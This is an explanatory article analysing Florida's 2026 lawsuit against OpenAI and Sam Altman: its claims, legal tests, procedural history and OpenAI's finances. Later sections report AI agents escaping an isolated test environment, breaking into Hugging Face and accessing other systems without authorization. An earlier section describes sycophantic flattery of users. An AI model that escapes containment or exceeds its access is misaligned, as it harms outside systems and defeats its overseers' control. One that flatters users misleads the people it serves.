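# Florida's allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of ChatGPT safety

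## The complaint and its central charge

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of distributing ChatGPT widely to make money and stay ahead of rivals, while knowing that it could harm children and other vulnerable people. The state wants damages, civil penalties and court orders that would change how OpenAI describes ChatGPT's risks and handles children's data. OpenAI called its protections for minors "industry leading" in a written statement to NPR, quoted in Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The company pointed to a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, a tool that predicts a user's age, and parental controls.

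Individuals had already sued OpenAI over suicides, delusions and killings, but Florida's suit appears to be the first by a state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The case is at an early stage. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) reports that the state then asked for a temporary injunction, an order restraining OpenAI while the case is pending.

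### The parties

Florida's Department of Legal Affairs, headed by Attorney General James Uthmeier, filed the complaint in the Circuit Court of the Tenth Judicial Circuit, a state court in Highlands County. The department says ChatGPT has thousands of users in the county.

"OpenAI" in the complaint means five companies. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that governs the rest. OpenAI Group PBC is the main for-profit company, OpenAI OpCo runs ChatGPT and its subscriptions, OpenAI Holdings owns the technology, and OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent. Altman is also a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and chose which features went into production. The complaint cites no source for either allegation, though much of the case against him as an individual depends on them.

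### The investigations of April 2026

Uthmeier had announced an investigation of OpenAI in a post on X on 9 April, as Fabbro (2026) reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. *Florida launches probe of OpenAI, citing CSAM, other 'evils'* (Swift, 2026) lists the investigation's subjects as child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of suicide and self-harm. Uthmeier's post also mentioned the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

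On 21 April, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a separate criminal investigation into that shooting in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). State prosecutors had read the suspected gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it, and the prosecutors wanted to know whether that rule could apply to OpenAI. According to the announcement, they subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, and charts of its management. OpenAI said it was not responsible for the shooting and was cooperating, Bloomberg Law reported.

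Florida filed the lawsuit less than six weeks later, while the criminal investigation was still open. It is a civil case, so the state is asking for money and court orders rather than a conviction.

### Chatbots, models and releases

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT is a website and phone app for using one. The replies come from a model, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Given the conversation so far, the model computes which fragments of text are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

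OpenAI's engineers train the model that generates ChatGPT's replies rather than writing the replies by hand. Training first adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Then people write examples of good answers and rate the model's own attempts, and further training shifts the parameters towards the answers people preferred. This second stage has a large effect on a chatbot's manner, including how often it refuses requests and how warmly it talks. But a model trained on people's approval may also learn to agree with users and flatter them whether or not they are right, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Florida describes sycophancy in ChatGPT as a feature that OpenAI designed to keep people talking. Sycophancy can also be an unwanted side effect of training, which would imply something very different about what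 the company intended.

Developers cannot predict all of a model's answers by inspecting its parameters, so they have to test it. Before release, staff and outside experts give the model dangerous or misleading requests and check its responses. OpenAI also has a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, for testing models for catastrophic risks. Any such test covers a tiny share of what the public will later type. What OpenAI "knew" about a model therefore depends on what its tests had found, what users and outside researchers had reported since, and who in the company had seen the results.

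OpenAI releases a model by putting it into ChatGPT, and can still retrain, replace or withdraw it afterwards. The company also controls the product around the model, including the age checks, the parental controls and the memory feature, which carries details from past conversations into new ones. An allegation about flattery mostly concerns the model, while one about missing age checks concerns the product around it. OpenAI could have changed either the model or the product without changing the other.

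The complaint names these models:

- GPT-3.5 (2022), which ran the first public version of ChatGPT
- GPT-4 (2023)
- GPT-4o (May 2024), which handles text, images and sound, and which the state links to several deaths
- the o-series (from 2024), built to reason through a problem before answering
- GPT-4.5 (2025), which people in an experiment took for human more often than they did the real human
- GPT-5 (7 August 2025)
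- GPT-5.4 (March 2026)
- GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026)

The dates are needed to match evidence to a model. The Florida Attorney General's Office ties five of the users it names to GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released several successors by the time the office sued. A test or a death that involved GPT-4o shows little about GPT-5.5. The complaint is also an unreliable guide to the technology. The state writes that versions before the latest ones relied solely on their training data and could not search the web, but fifteen paragraphs later it quotes OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of a ChatGPT agent that could plan and book a trip.

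### Four claims inside one charge

In the press release about the suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's summary was that OpenAI and Altman "prioritized speed to market and commercial gain over user safety" and disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company. That charge combines four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others:

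1. OpenAI and Altman knew that ChatGPT was dangerous (paragraphs 5 and 157 to 161 of the complaint).
2. They cut safety work short, or overrode the people doing it (paragraphs 144, 145 and 163 to 167).
3. They did this for the sake of growth (paragraphs 5, 163 and 170).
4. People in Florida came to harm as a result (paragraphs 92 to 98 and 171).

Much of what Florida quotes to show what OpenAI knew is about a different danger from the one it is suing over. The state cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and his later worries about AI that designs pathogens or hacks computers. Someone can believe all of that about future systems without knowing that a present-day chatbot will help a teenager plan a suicide. A passage from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is much more relevant, because in it the company warned that the model, given unsafe input, might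 produce undesirable content such as advice on committing crimes. But that general warning does not show that the company knew a particular safeguard fails in long conversations with distressed people.

The claim about safety work covers both hurried testing and Altman's own conduct. The state's main example of hurried testing is GPT-4o, which it says OpenAI evaluated in one week when the job needed months. The state also alleges that Altman told directors a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time on GPT-4o. The two kinds of conduct need separate evidence because the company could be at fault for a rushed test even if Altman did not personally make that decision.

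Motive is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because a company could release a product early for more than one reason. OpenAI's stated policy is iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning about safety from their use. In an April 2025 talk, Altman defended it as the way the company learned to build safe systems "while the stakes are relatively low". The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes the remark as evidence that OpenAI deliberately gave up safety to keep its product on the market, but the remark alone fits either explanation. The state is also not entirely consistent about what "growth" means. In some paragraphs the goal is a fortune, and in others it is to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A company might pursue both, but a diary entry about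 getting rich is evidence only that it wanted a fortune.

The state describes two violent episodes in Florida, the Florida State University shooting and the killing of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. Several of its other cases happened elsewhere, including in Texas, Maine, Las Vegas and British Columbia. Those cases may help to show what ChatGPT is capable of, or what OpenAI should have learned, but they are not injuries to Floridians. The words "as a result" are also in dispute. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida lawsuit accuses OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman of endangering children* (2026), OpenAI's position on the university shooting is that ChatGPT only surfaced information already widely available online.

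### How the complaint is arranged

After the formalities, the complaint sets out the alleged facts in seven parts. Ten counts, in paragraphs 172 to 308, then apply various laws to those facts.

| Part | Paragraphs | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 31–46 | OpenAI's history and how ChatGPT works |
| II | 47–58 | Advertising of ChatGPT as safe and reliable |
| III | 59–64 | Errors and invented information |
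| IV | 65–103 | Risks to young users, deaths and violence |
| V | 104–125 | Flattery, dependence and effects on thinking |
| VI | 126–156 | Altman's conduct as a manager |
| VII | 157–171 | What OpenAI and Altman knew, and the GPT-4o launch |

Most of the complaint's case about what OpenAI knew and what it prioritized is in parts VI and VII, which take up 46 of the 171 paragraphs before the counts. Part IV is the place to start on whether ChatGPT hurts people, but it has far less on why OpenAI acted as it did.

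There are some exceptions. Part I includes executives' private notes from 2017 about turning the nonprofit into a profit-making company. In part V the state argues that flattery earns OpenAI money, because longer conversations yield training data and lead users to pay for subscriptions. In part IV it asserts that OpenAI knows children under 13 use ChatGPT, reasoning that the company must know because the press has reported it so widely. That inference is fairly reasonable, but the state offers no record of anyone at OpenAI discussing the matter.

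### How to read a complaint

A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit and sets out what the plaintiff intends to prove. When it is filed, the defendant has not yet answered, and the two sides have usually not exchanged documents or questioned each other's witnesses under oath.

In paragraph 8 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, such as OpenAI's slogan "Built with safety in mind", a screenshot of which opens the complaint. The office pleads everything else "upon information and belief", which means that it thinks the allegations are true but does not claim to know them first-hand. This includes its allegations about what happened inside the company, on which three of the four claims depend heavily.

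Most of the complaint's 128 footnotes cite press reports, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the complaint "largely draws on news articles and other public reports". The footnotes cite OpenAI documents that the company published itself, but nothing it handed over under the April subpoena. Even for the university shooting, where prosecutors had the conversations themselves, the state quotes ChatGPT's words from a lawsuit by a victim's widow.

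The complaint relies heavily on a *New Yorker* article of April 2026 by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people for it. Twenty-three footnotes cite the article, including 21 of the 32 in part VI. Because these citations share one source, they don't independently confirm the state's claims, and much of part VI would lose its support if OpenAI could discredit the reporting. Other material about the company's inner workings comes from firmer sources, namely sworn testimony and the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which both became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state mostly cites news coverage of that case, so the original testimony and diary entries are worth consulting.

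Some of the most serious allegations have no footnote. These include paragraph 144, on what Altman told the board about GPT-4, and paragraphs 163 and 164, where the state alleges that OpenAI moved up the GPT-4o launch to beat Google and tested the model for a week. Paragraph 166 contains several quotations about that testing, but its only footnote is a further allegation, that the rushed review led two senior researchers to leave. Readers have to look outside the complaint for the source of these claims. The missing footnotes don't make the claims false, and Florida's rules don't require a plaintiff to prove its case when it files.

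## What Florida has to prove and where the case stands

Florida could win this case without proving that OpenAI put growth first. None of the legal tests the state sets out for its ten counts requires it to show why the company acted as it did, and several don't require proof that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous. The allegations about profit and haste mostly affect how severe the consequences could be and whether Altman is personally liable.

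The table shows the state of mind each count requires. It uses the tests set out in the Florida Attorney General's Office's complaint, and OpenAI may argue that Florida law requires more.

| Count | Claim | Must Florida prove knowledge or carelessness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Unfair practices | Neither |
| II | Unconscionable practices | Neither |
| III | Deceptive practices | Neither |
| IV | Collecting young children's data | Knowledge that a user is a child, unless the service is directed to children |
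| V | Negligence | Carelessness |
| VI | Gross negligence | Conscious disregard or indifference |
| VII | Design defect | Neither |
| VIII | Failure to warn | Neither in name, but the state alleges "known hazards" |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Ordinarily knowledge |
| X | Public nuisance | Neither in the state's definition, but it alleges unreasonable conduct |

### The consumer protection counts

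The first four counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law. It bans unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices in trade, and each type has its own test.

A practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is also immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. The state adds an injury test, under which the injury must be substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The state covers this whole injury test in one sentence, paragraph 183. Neither test depends on what the company knew. The state lists ten unfair practices, including offering ChatGPT without adequate safety testing. To succeed on that one, it would have to show that the testing was inadequate and that consumers were harmed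 as a result, but not why OpenAI hurried. OpenAI probably has the most room to argue about benefits, since the state itself says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida.

To prove unconscionability, Florida must show both that one side had no meaningful choice and that the contract terms unreasonably favoured the other side. On choice, the state argues that OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and that children have no realistic chance to bargain. On the terms, it argues that OpenAI misled people about safety and left out adequate safety features. This looks like one of the weaker counts, because its arguments about the terms are complaints about advertising and the product, and the state doesn't point to an unfair term in the contract.

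A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The test concerns the likely effect on consumers, so OpenAI could lose even if it sincerely believed its own advertising. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as safe, adequately tested, capable of complex tasks and having human characteristics, and that it fails to warn of ChatGPT's dangers. A lot depends on how definite the statements were. OpenAI could reply that "Built with safety in mind" is too vague for anyone to rely on. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which the state quotes from the company's LinkedIn page, is a more specific promise that evidence could contradict.

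Count IV is based on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires certain online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. The state argues that violating COPPA is automatically an unfair practice under FDUTPA. COPPA covers services directed to children, and also any operator with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child. Florida may well have to prove knowledge here, but of a user's age rather than of any danger. The state alleges that OpenAI knows that children under 13 use ChatGPT and can register with a false date of birth. Knowing that some unidentified users are children may not be the same as knowing that a particular user is one, and OpenAI could rely heavily on that difference.

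### Negligence and defective products

Counts V to VIII are claims an injured person would usually bring. The state asserts that the attorney general may bring them whenever the public interest requires, but in these counts it cites no statute or case for that power. In all four, it has to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial and sufficiently direct cause of harm in Florida. That is a heavier burden than in the deception count, where a statement only has to be likely to mislead.

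To prove ordinary negligence, Florida has to show that OpenAI owed people a duty of care and fell short of it, and that the harm was foreseeable. The alleged failings are an unsafe design, too little testing and a lack of warnings. Warnings from OpenAI's own staff would help show that the harm was foreseeable, but outside research or earlier incidents could show this without them.

Gross negligence is the count closest to the state's public story about OpenAI, and one of the hardest to prove. The state alleges conduct so reckless that it amounted to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. As examples, it says that OpenAI ignored precautions urged by its own scientists and that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. The state also makes a weaker allegation, that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger,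 but people can't consciously disregard a danger they only should have noticed. Florida would have a much stronger case with a document or a witness showing that a specific warning reached the people who decided on the release.

The two product counts use strict liability, under which a maker can be responsible for a defective product even if it took care. The state offers several routes to showing that ChatGPT's design is defective:

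- It is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, because people don't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence.
- Its dangers outweigh its benefits.
- OpenAI could have used a reasonable alternative design that reduced the risk.

The first is the most straightforward. On the second, the state's list of dangers includes human extinction, but Altman's fears about future AI are very weak evidence about the design of the chatbot Floridians were using. On the third, the state suggests that OpenAI could have listened to its scientists and kept its safety research teams, but those are changes to how the company is run, not to the chatbot's design. The state's other suggestion, to leave out "the harm-causing features", is about the product but vague. Florida has better candidates elsewhere in the complaint, such as verifying users' ages or leaving the memory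 feature off by default.

Failure to warn is also a strict liability count, but the state still refers to "known hazards associated with normal use" and alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT would lead to these harms. In practice, much of the argument about warnings would probably be about what OpenAI knew, or could have known, by a given date.

### Fraud and public nuisance

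In Count IX, the only count that leaves out Altman, Florida alleges that OpenAI made false claims about teenagers' safety to attract users, and that Floridians relied on those claims. Fraud ordinarily requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The state pleads that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes carelessness. If the court requires actual knowledge, Florida will need evidence of what people at OpenAI believed about teenagers' safety when the company made the claims.

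Public nuisance is the broadest count. The state defines a nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, and asks the court for money and an order to end it. Taken literally, that definition would cover many lawful products, so the state also alleges that OpenAI acted unreasonably, citing the conduct alleged in the other nine counts. If most of those counts fail, this one will be hard to sustain.

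### Where a growth motive matters

The state mentions the pursuit of profit in only two of the counts. In Count III, it accuses OpenAI of claiming to test ChatGPT adequately while undermining safety for profit. The claim about testing would be just as misleading if OpenAI had cut the tests short for some other reason. Motive matters more in the second, the gross negligence count. A company that expected to gain from an early release had a reason to dismiss warnings, which makes it easier to believe that it did so deliberately. The state would still have to prove that somebody received the warnings.

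Motive could also affect punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish a defendant. The state reserves the right to seek them for gross negligence, design defect and failure to warn. Jurors would probably judge a company more harshly for accepting a known danger to make money than for honestly misjudging a risk.

Altman is a defendant in nine of the ten counts. A chief executive is not ordinarily liable for everything a company does, so Florida has to connect him to particular decisions. It alleges that he took part in, directed or approved the unlawful conduct and personally benefited from it. It also alleges that he overruled staff who asked for more testing, and evidence that he wanted to beat a competitor might explain why he would do that. But wanting the company to grow wouldn't make him liable for a decision that other people made without him.

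A good motive is not much of a defence either. If iterative deployment really was OpenAI's reason for releasing models early, that would count against a finding of gross negligence, but ChatGPT could still have a defective design, and the advertising could still mislead people.

### Penalties and other remedies

FDUTPA allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the statute, as the state quotes it, a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" it was treating consumers unfairly or deceiving them, so Florida only has to show carelessness.

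If a court found 20,000 violations and imposed the maximum for each, the penalty would be 20,000 × $10,000, or $200 million. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as one violation, and the state doesn't propose a method in the complaint. Here are some of the possibilities:

- **One for each deception listed in Count III.** There are five, so the maximum would be $50,000.
- **One for each Florida child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected.** The state estimates that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users this young in Florida, which would put the maximum in the hundreds of millions.
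- **One for each user in Florida.** With millions of users, the maximum would be more than $10 billion.

The evidence about OpenAI's behaviour could be the same in all three cases. These are also maximums, and a court could impose much less.

The state also wants damages, including triple damages, though it doesn't explain in any of the ten counts why it would be entitled to triple them. Under FDUTPA it seeks restitution, which returns money to consumers, and disgorgement, which takes away a defendant's gains. It also asks for permanent orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and against collecting data from children under 13 without notifying parents, getting their consent and providing other protections.

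### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's reported filings in Florida's suit are about which court should hear the case. The company has said more about the substance in private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. The widow of one of the two people killed is suing for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). Some of those claims closely resemble the state's.

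OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argued that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans, and that the law did not oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped him. By October 2026 it had asked the court to dismiss three suits, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It argued that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

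These defences would help OpenAI much more against some of Florida's counts than others. If ChatGPT isn't a product, the two strict liability counts fail, but the consumer protection counts would survive because FDUTPA covers "any good or service". The argument that a third party's crime broke the chain of causation could help OpenAI with a shooting. It is less useful where a user died by suicide, because no third party committed a crime, and it is irrelevant to advertising and children's data. Florida's theory doesn't depend on what OpenAI could have known about one gunman, because the state argues that the danger was foreseeable across a very large number of users.

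Whether ChatGPT merely supplied facts is in dispute. *Reason* sided with the company, arguing that the chatbot seems to have given neutral answers to questions that didn't obviously reveal a murderous purpose. The widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has also told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

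A federal judge in Florida has already considered the free speech defence in a case against Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to AI characters. A mother named Garcia sued the company over a suicide, and her claims included strict product liability and violations of FDUTPA, as Law360 reported in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. In its motion to dismiss, which appears in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. It argued that the First Amendment bars liability for allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to suicide, and that product liability law doesn't apply to a service.

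On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims on free speech grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The ruling is encouraging for Florida, but it only allowed the case to continue, and it doesn't bind the state court in Highlands County. A free speech defence is strongest where Florida objects to the content of ChatGPT's answers. It offers less protection for misleading advertisements, and very little for the collection of children's data.

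### To federal court and back

OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit from state court to the federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). A defendant can remove a case to federal court when it raises a question of federal law, and OpenAI argued that this one did because the state relies on COPPA.

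Florida asked Cannon on 10 July to send the case back to state court. It said it was not suing or seeking relief under COPPA and had expressly disclaimed all federal claims. It argued that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its state-law claims. The state also wanted OpenAI to pay its legal costs, arguing that the company had no reasonable basis for removing the case. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, as Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

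The federal court agreed with Florida that the case belonged in state court. According to Mealey's report of 10 September, it held that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims that rest on a violation of federal law. It also held that "complete preemption" did not apply. That doctrine covers the few areas where federal law displaces state law so fully that a state claim counts as a federal one. The court did not decide whether the allegations are true. OpenAI may still be able to argue in state court that COPPA overrides Count IV, because ordinary preemption is a defence that a state judge can hear.

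### The motion for a temporary injunction

Florida filed its motion in the Highlands County court on 28 September. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes the orders it wants. They would require OpenAI to:

- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
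- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- curb the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

The requests about young children's data and misrepresentation match the orders that Florida sought in June. The first two requests go much further, because in June the state wanted parental consent for data from children under 13 but did not specifically ask the court to bar every minor or to restrict the development of future models. Florida could argue that both requests fall within its general demand for an end to unfair practices, one of which is offering a dangerous product without adequate testing. But while the ban on minors would apply only in Florida, OpenAI can't easily stop developing a model in just one state, so a county court would in effect be controlling the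 research of a company based in San Francisco.

The June complaint is about conversations between ChatGPT and its users, but much of the September motion is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The motion relies heavily on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cites an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. Walker and Lotz note that the motion draws on *Axios* reporting about tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Most of the incidents that investigators have examined are not known to have caused real-world harm.

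The motion still covers child safety, including the COPPA allegations and a researcher's remark that ChatGPT has "no guardrails". But the agent incidents support a different accusation from the one Florida made in June, when it alleged that OpenAI understood the danger of its product and sold it anyway. The state now also argues that OpenAI can't control its own systems and that some of the intrusions happened without the company's knowledge, as Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. Both accusations could be true, but an agent's escape from a test in 2026 is almost no evidence of what OpenAI knew in 2024 about GPT-4o and distressed teenagers. It is much better evidence that the company's present safeguards are inadequate, which is what matters for an order about future models.

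A court considering a temporary injunction usually asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether waiting for a trial would cause harm that money can't repair. Florida might persuade the judge on both points about children's data and still fail on model development, because the agent incidents are only loosely connected to the consumer claims in the complaint.

The state has tried to use OpenAI's statements to close that gap. In its motion, it says the defendants have publicly endorsed the restraint and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Attorney General Uthmeier said that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, he could join the request. But a company can support rules for its whole industry without agreeing to a court order that binds it alone. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a similar point to *Axios*, saying the company wanted to work with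 states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

OpenAI had also recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The state can treat the pause as an admission that the danger is real. OpenAI can cite it as evidence that it will slow down for safety without a court order, which would weaken both the case for an injunction and the state's wider claim about the company's priorities. As of early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported a written opposition from OpenAI, a hearing or a ruling on the motion.

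### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit is much closer to Florida's September motion than to its June complaint, because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests advanced models rather than how ChatGPT affects children.

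Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC; Altman is not named. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. At that rate, 20,000 violations would cost each defendant $50 million, a quarter of Florida's maximum.

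California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right and cover the same kinds of incident, OpenAI knew of far more incidents than it told the public about. Florida alleges that OpenAI similarly knew more about harm to users than it disclosed, but its complaint mostly lacks this kind of evidence and relies largely on news reports to show what OpenAI knew.

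OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Pusateri as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

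## Evidence about money and growth targets

When Florida filed its suit, Attorney General Uthmeier said that OpenAI and Altman had "chosen profit over public safety", according to the Miami Herald's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. The state's account of OpenAI's financial history is mostly sound, and there is good evidence from outside the complaint that OpenAI tracks how often people return to ChatGPT and sets targets for it. The state has much less evidence connecting money to any particular decision about safety.

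### From a nonprofit to an $852 billion company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes that promise and describes how the company moved away from it. In March 2019 the nonprofit launched OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. According to the state, Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed lifting the cap. The state says the Japanese investment group SoftBank then put in $40 billion, half of it on condition that the cap was gone by early 2026. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40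 current and former employees, reports the same date.

Florida's account of the restructuring misleadingly omits that the nonprofit kept control. The state describes the 2024 proposal as "doing away with the nonprofit's oversight" and then reports that OpenAI completed the restructuring. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), the nonprofit still controls the for-profit company and owns a stake worth about $130 billion. Florida accepts that the nonprofit has control elsewhere in the complaint, where it justifies suing the OpenAI Foundation by calling it the parent that "governs the OpenAI organization".

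The state also says OpenAI's valuation rose from about $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) confirms the second figure, giving a valuation of $852 billion, but the state gives no source for the first. If both figures are correct, the valuation rose about fiftyfold. Someone who invested at $17 billion would still have been below a hundredfold cap on returns, so the cap may not have restrained investors much even while it existed.

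A valuation is an estimate based on what investors pay for a share of the company, and OpenAI is far from profitable. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). But it spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). That spending included $19.2 billion on research and development and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the audited accounts. The company has told investors that it plans to commit about $600 billion to AI infrastructure by 2030.

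A company with those losses and plans depends on investors, who expect growth, so OpenAI was plausibly under pressure to add users. The losses are consistent with the state's claim that the defendants wanted to "amass large fortunes", because an executive can become rich from shares in a company that has never made a profit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The state alleges that Altman also benefited personally, but it gives no figure for his gain in its account of the facts.

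### Brockman's diary

The state's most quotable evidence of greed is a line from Brockman's private diary: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The diary surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from being a nonprofit. The jury in that case found that Musk had sued too late, so it never weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

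Fortune (2026) dates Brockman's line to September 2017 and Local News Matters to August 2017, while Sherwood News gives 21 August 2018. The 2018 date is almost certainly a mistake, because Brockman was writing about a chance "to get out from Elon", and Musk had already left OpenAI in February 2018. Brockman therefore wrote the line about five years before ChatGPT came out.

At the time, the founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit version of OpenAI. Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He testified that he faced "a fork in the road" between giving Musk total control and raising capital as a for-profit. The entry is good evidence that he wanted to be very rich and that this affected how he thought about the company's structure, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's safeguards, which did not exist yet. Brockman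 is also not a defendant.

Florida also quotes Brockman's line "[we] cannot say we are committed to the non-profit" as a sign that executives were already planning to turn a profit. OpenAI has published a longer extract from that entry, dated 6 November 2017. Brockman goes on to say that if three months later they turned the organisation into a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a public mission), "then it was a lie". In context, he was reluctant to make Musk a promise he might break. The extract doesn't clear him entirely, since he also predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI's post doesn't address the line about $1 billion, or another that Florida quotes, in which Brockman considers switching to a for-profit and remarks that "making the money for us sounds great and all".

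OpenAI says it wanted a for-profit arm to pay for computing. In an earlier post about the dispute, it said its founders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. The 2025 accounts show they were right about the cost. Brockman could have believed this argument and also wanted the money for himself.

### Does flattery make money?

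The state's most specific argument about motive links ChatGPT's agreeable manner to OpenAI's income:

1. ChatGPT agrees with users and flatters them.
2. They talk to it for longer, or come back more often.
3. The extra conversation gives OpenAI more training data, and more users pay for subscriptions or move to a costlier one.
4. OpenAI's market value rises.

The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to work this way.

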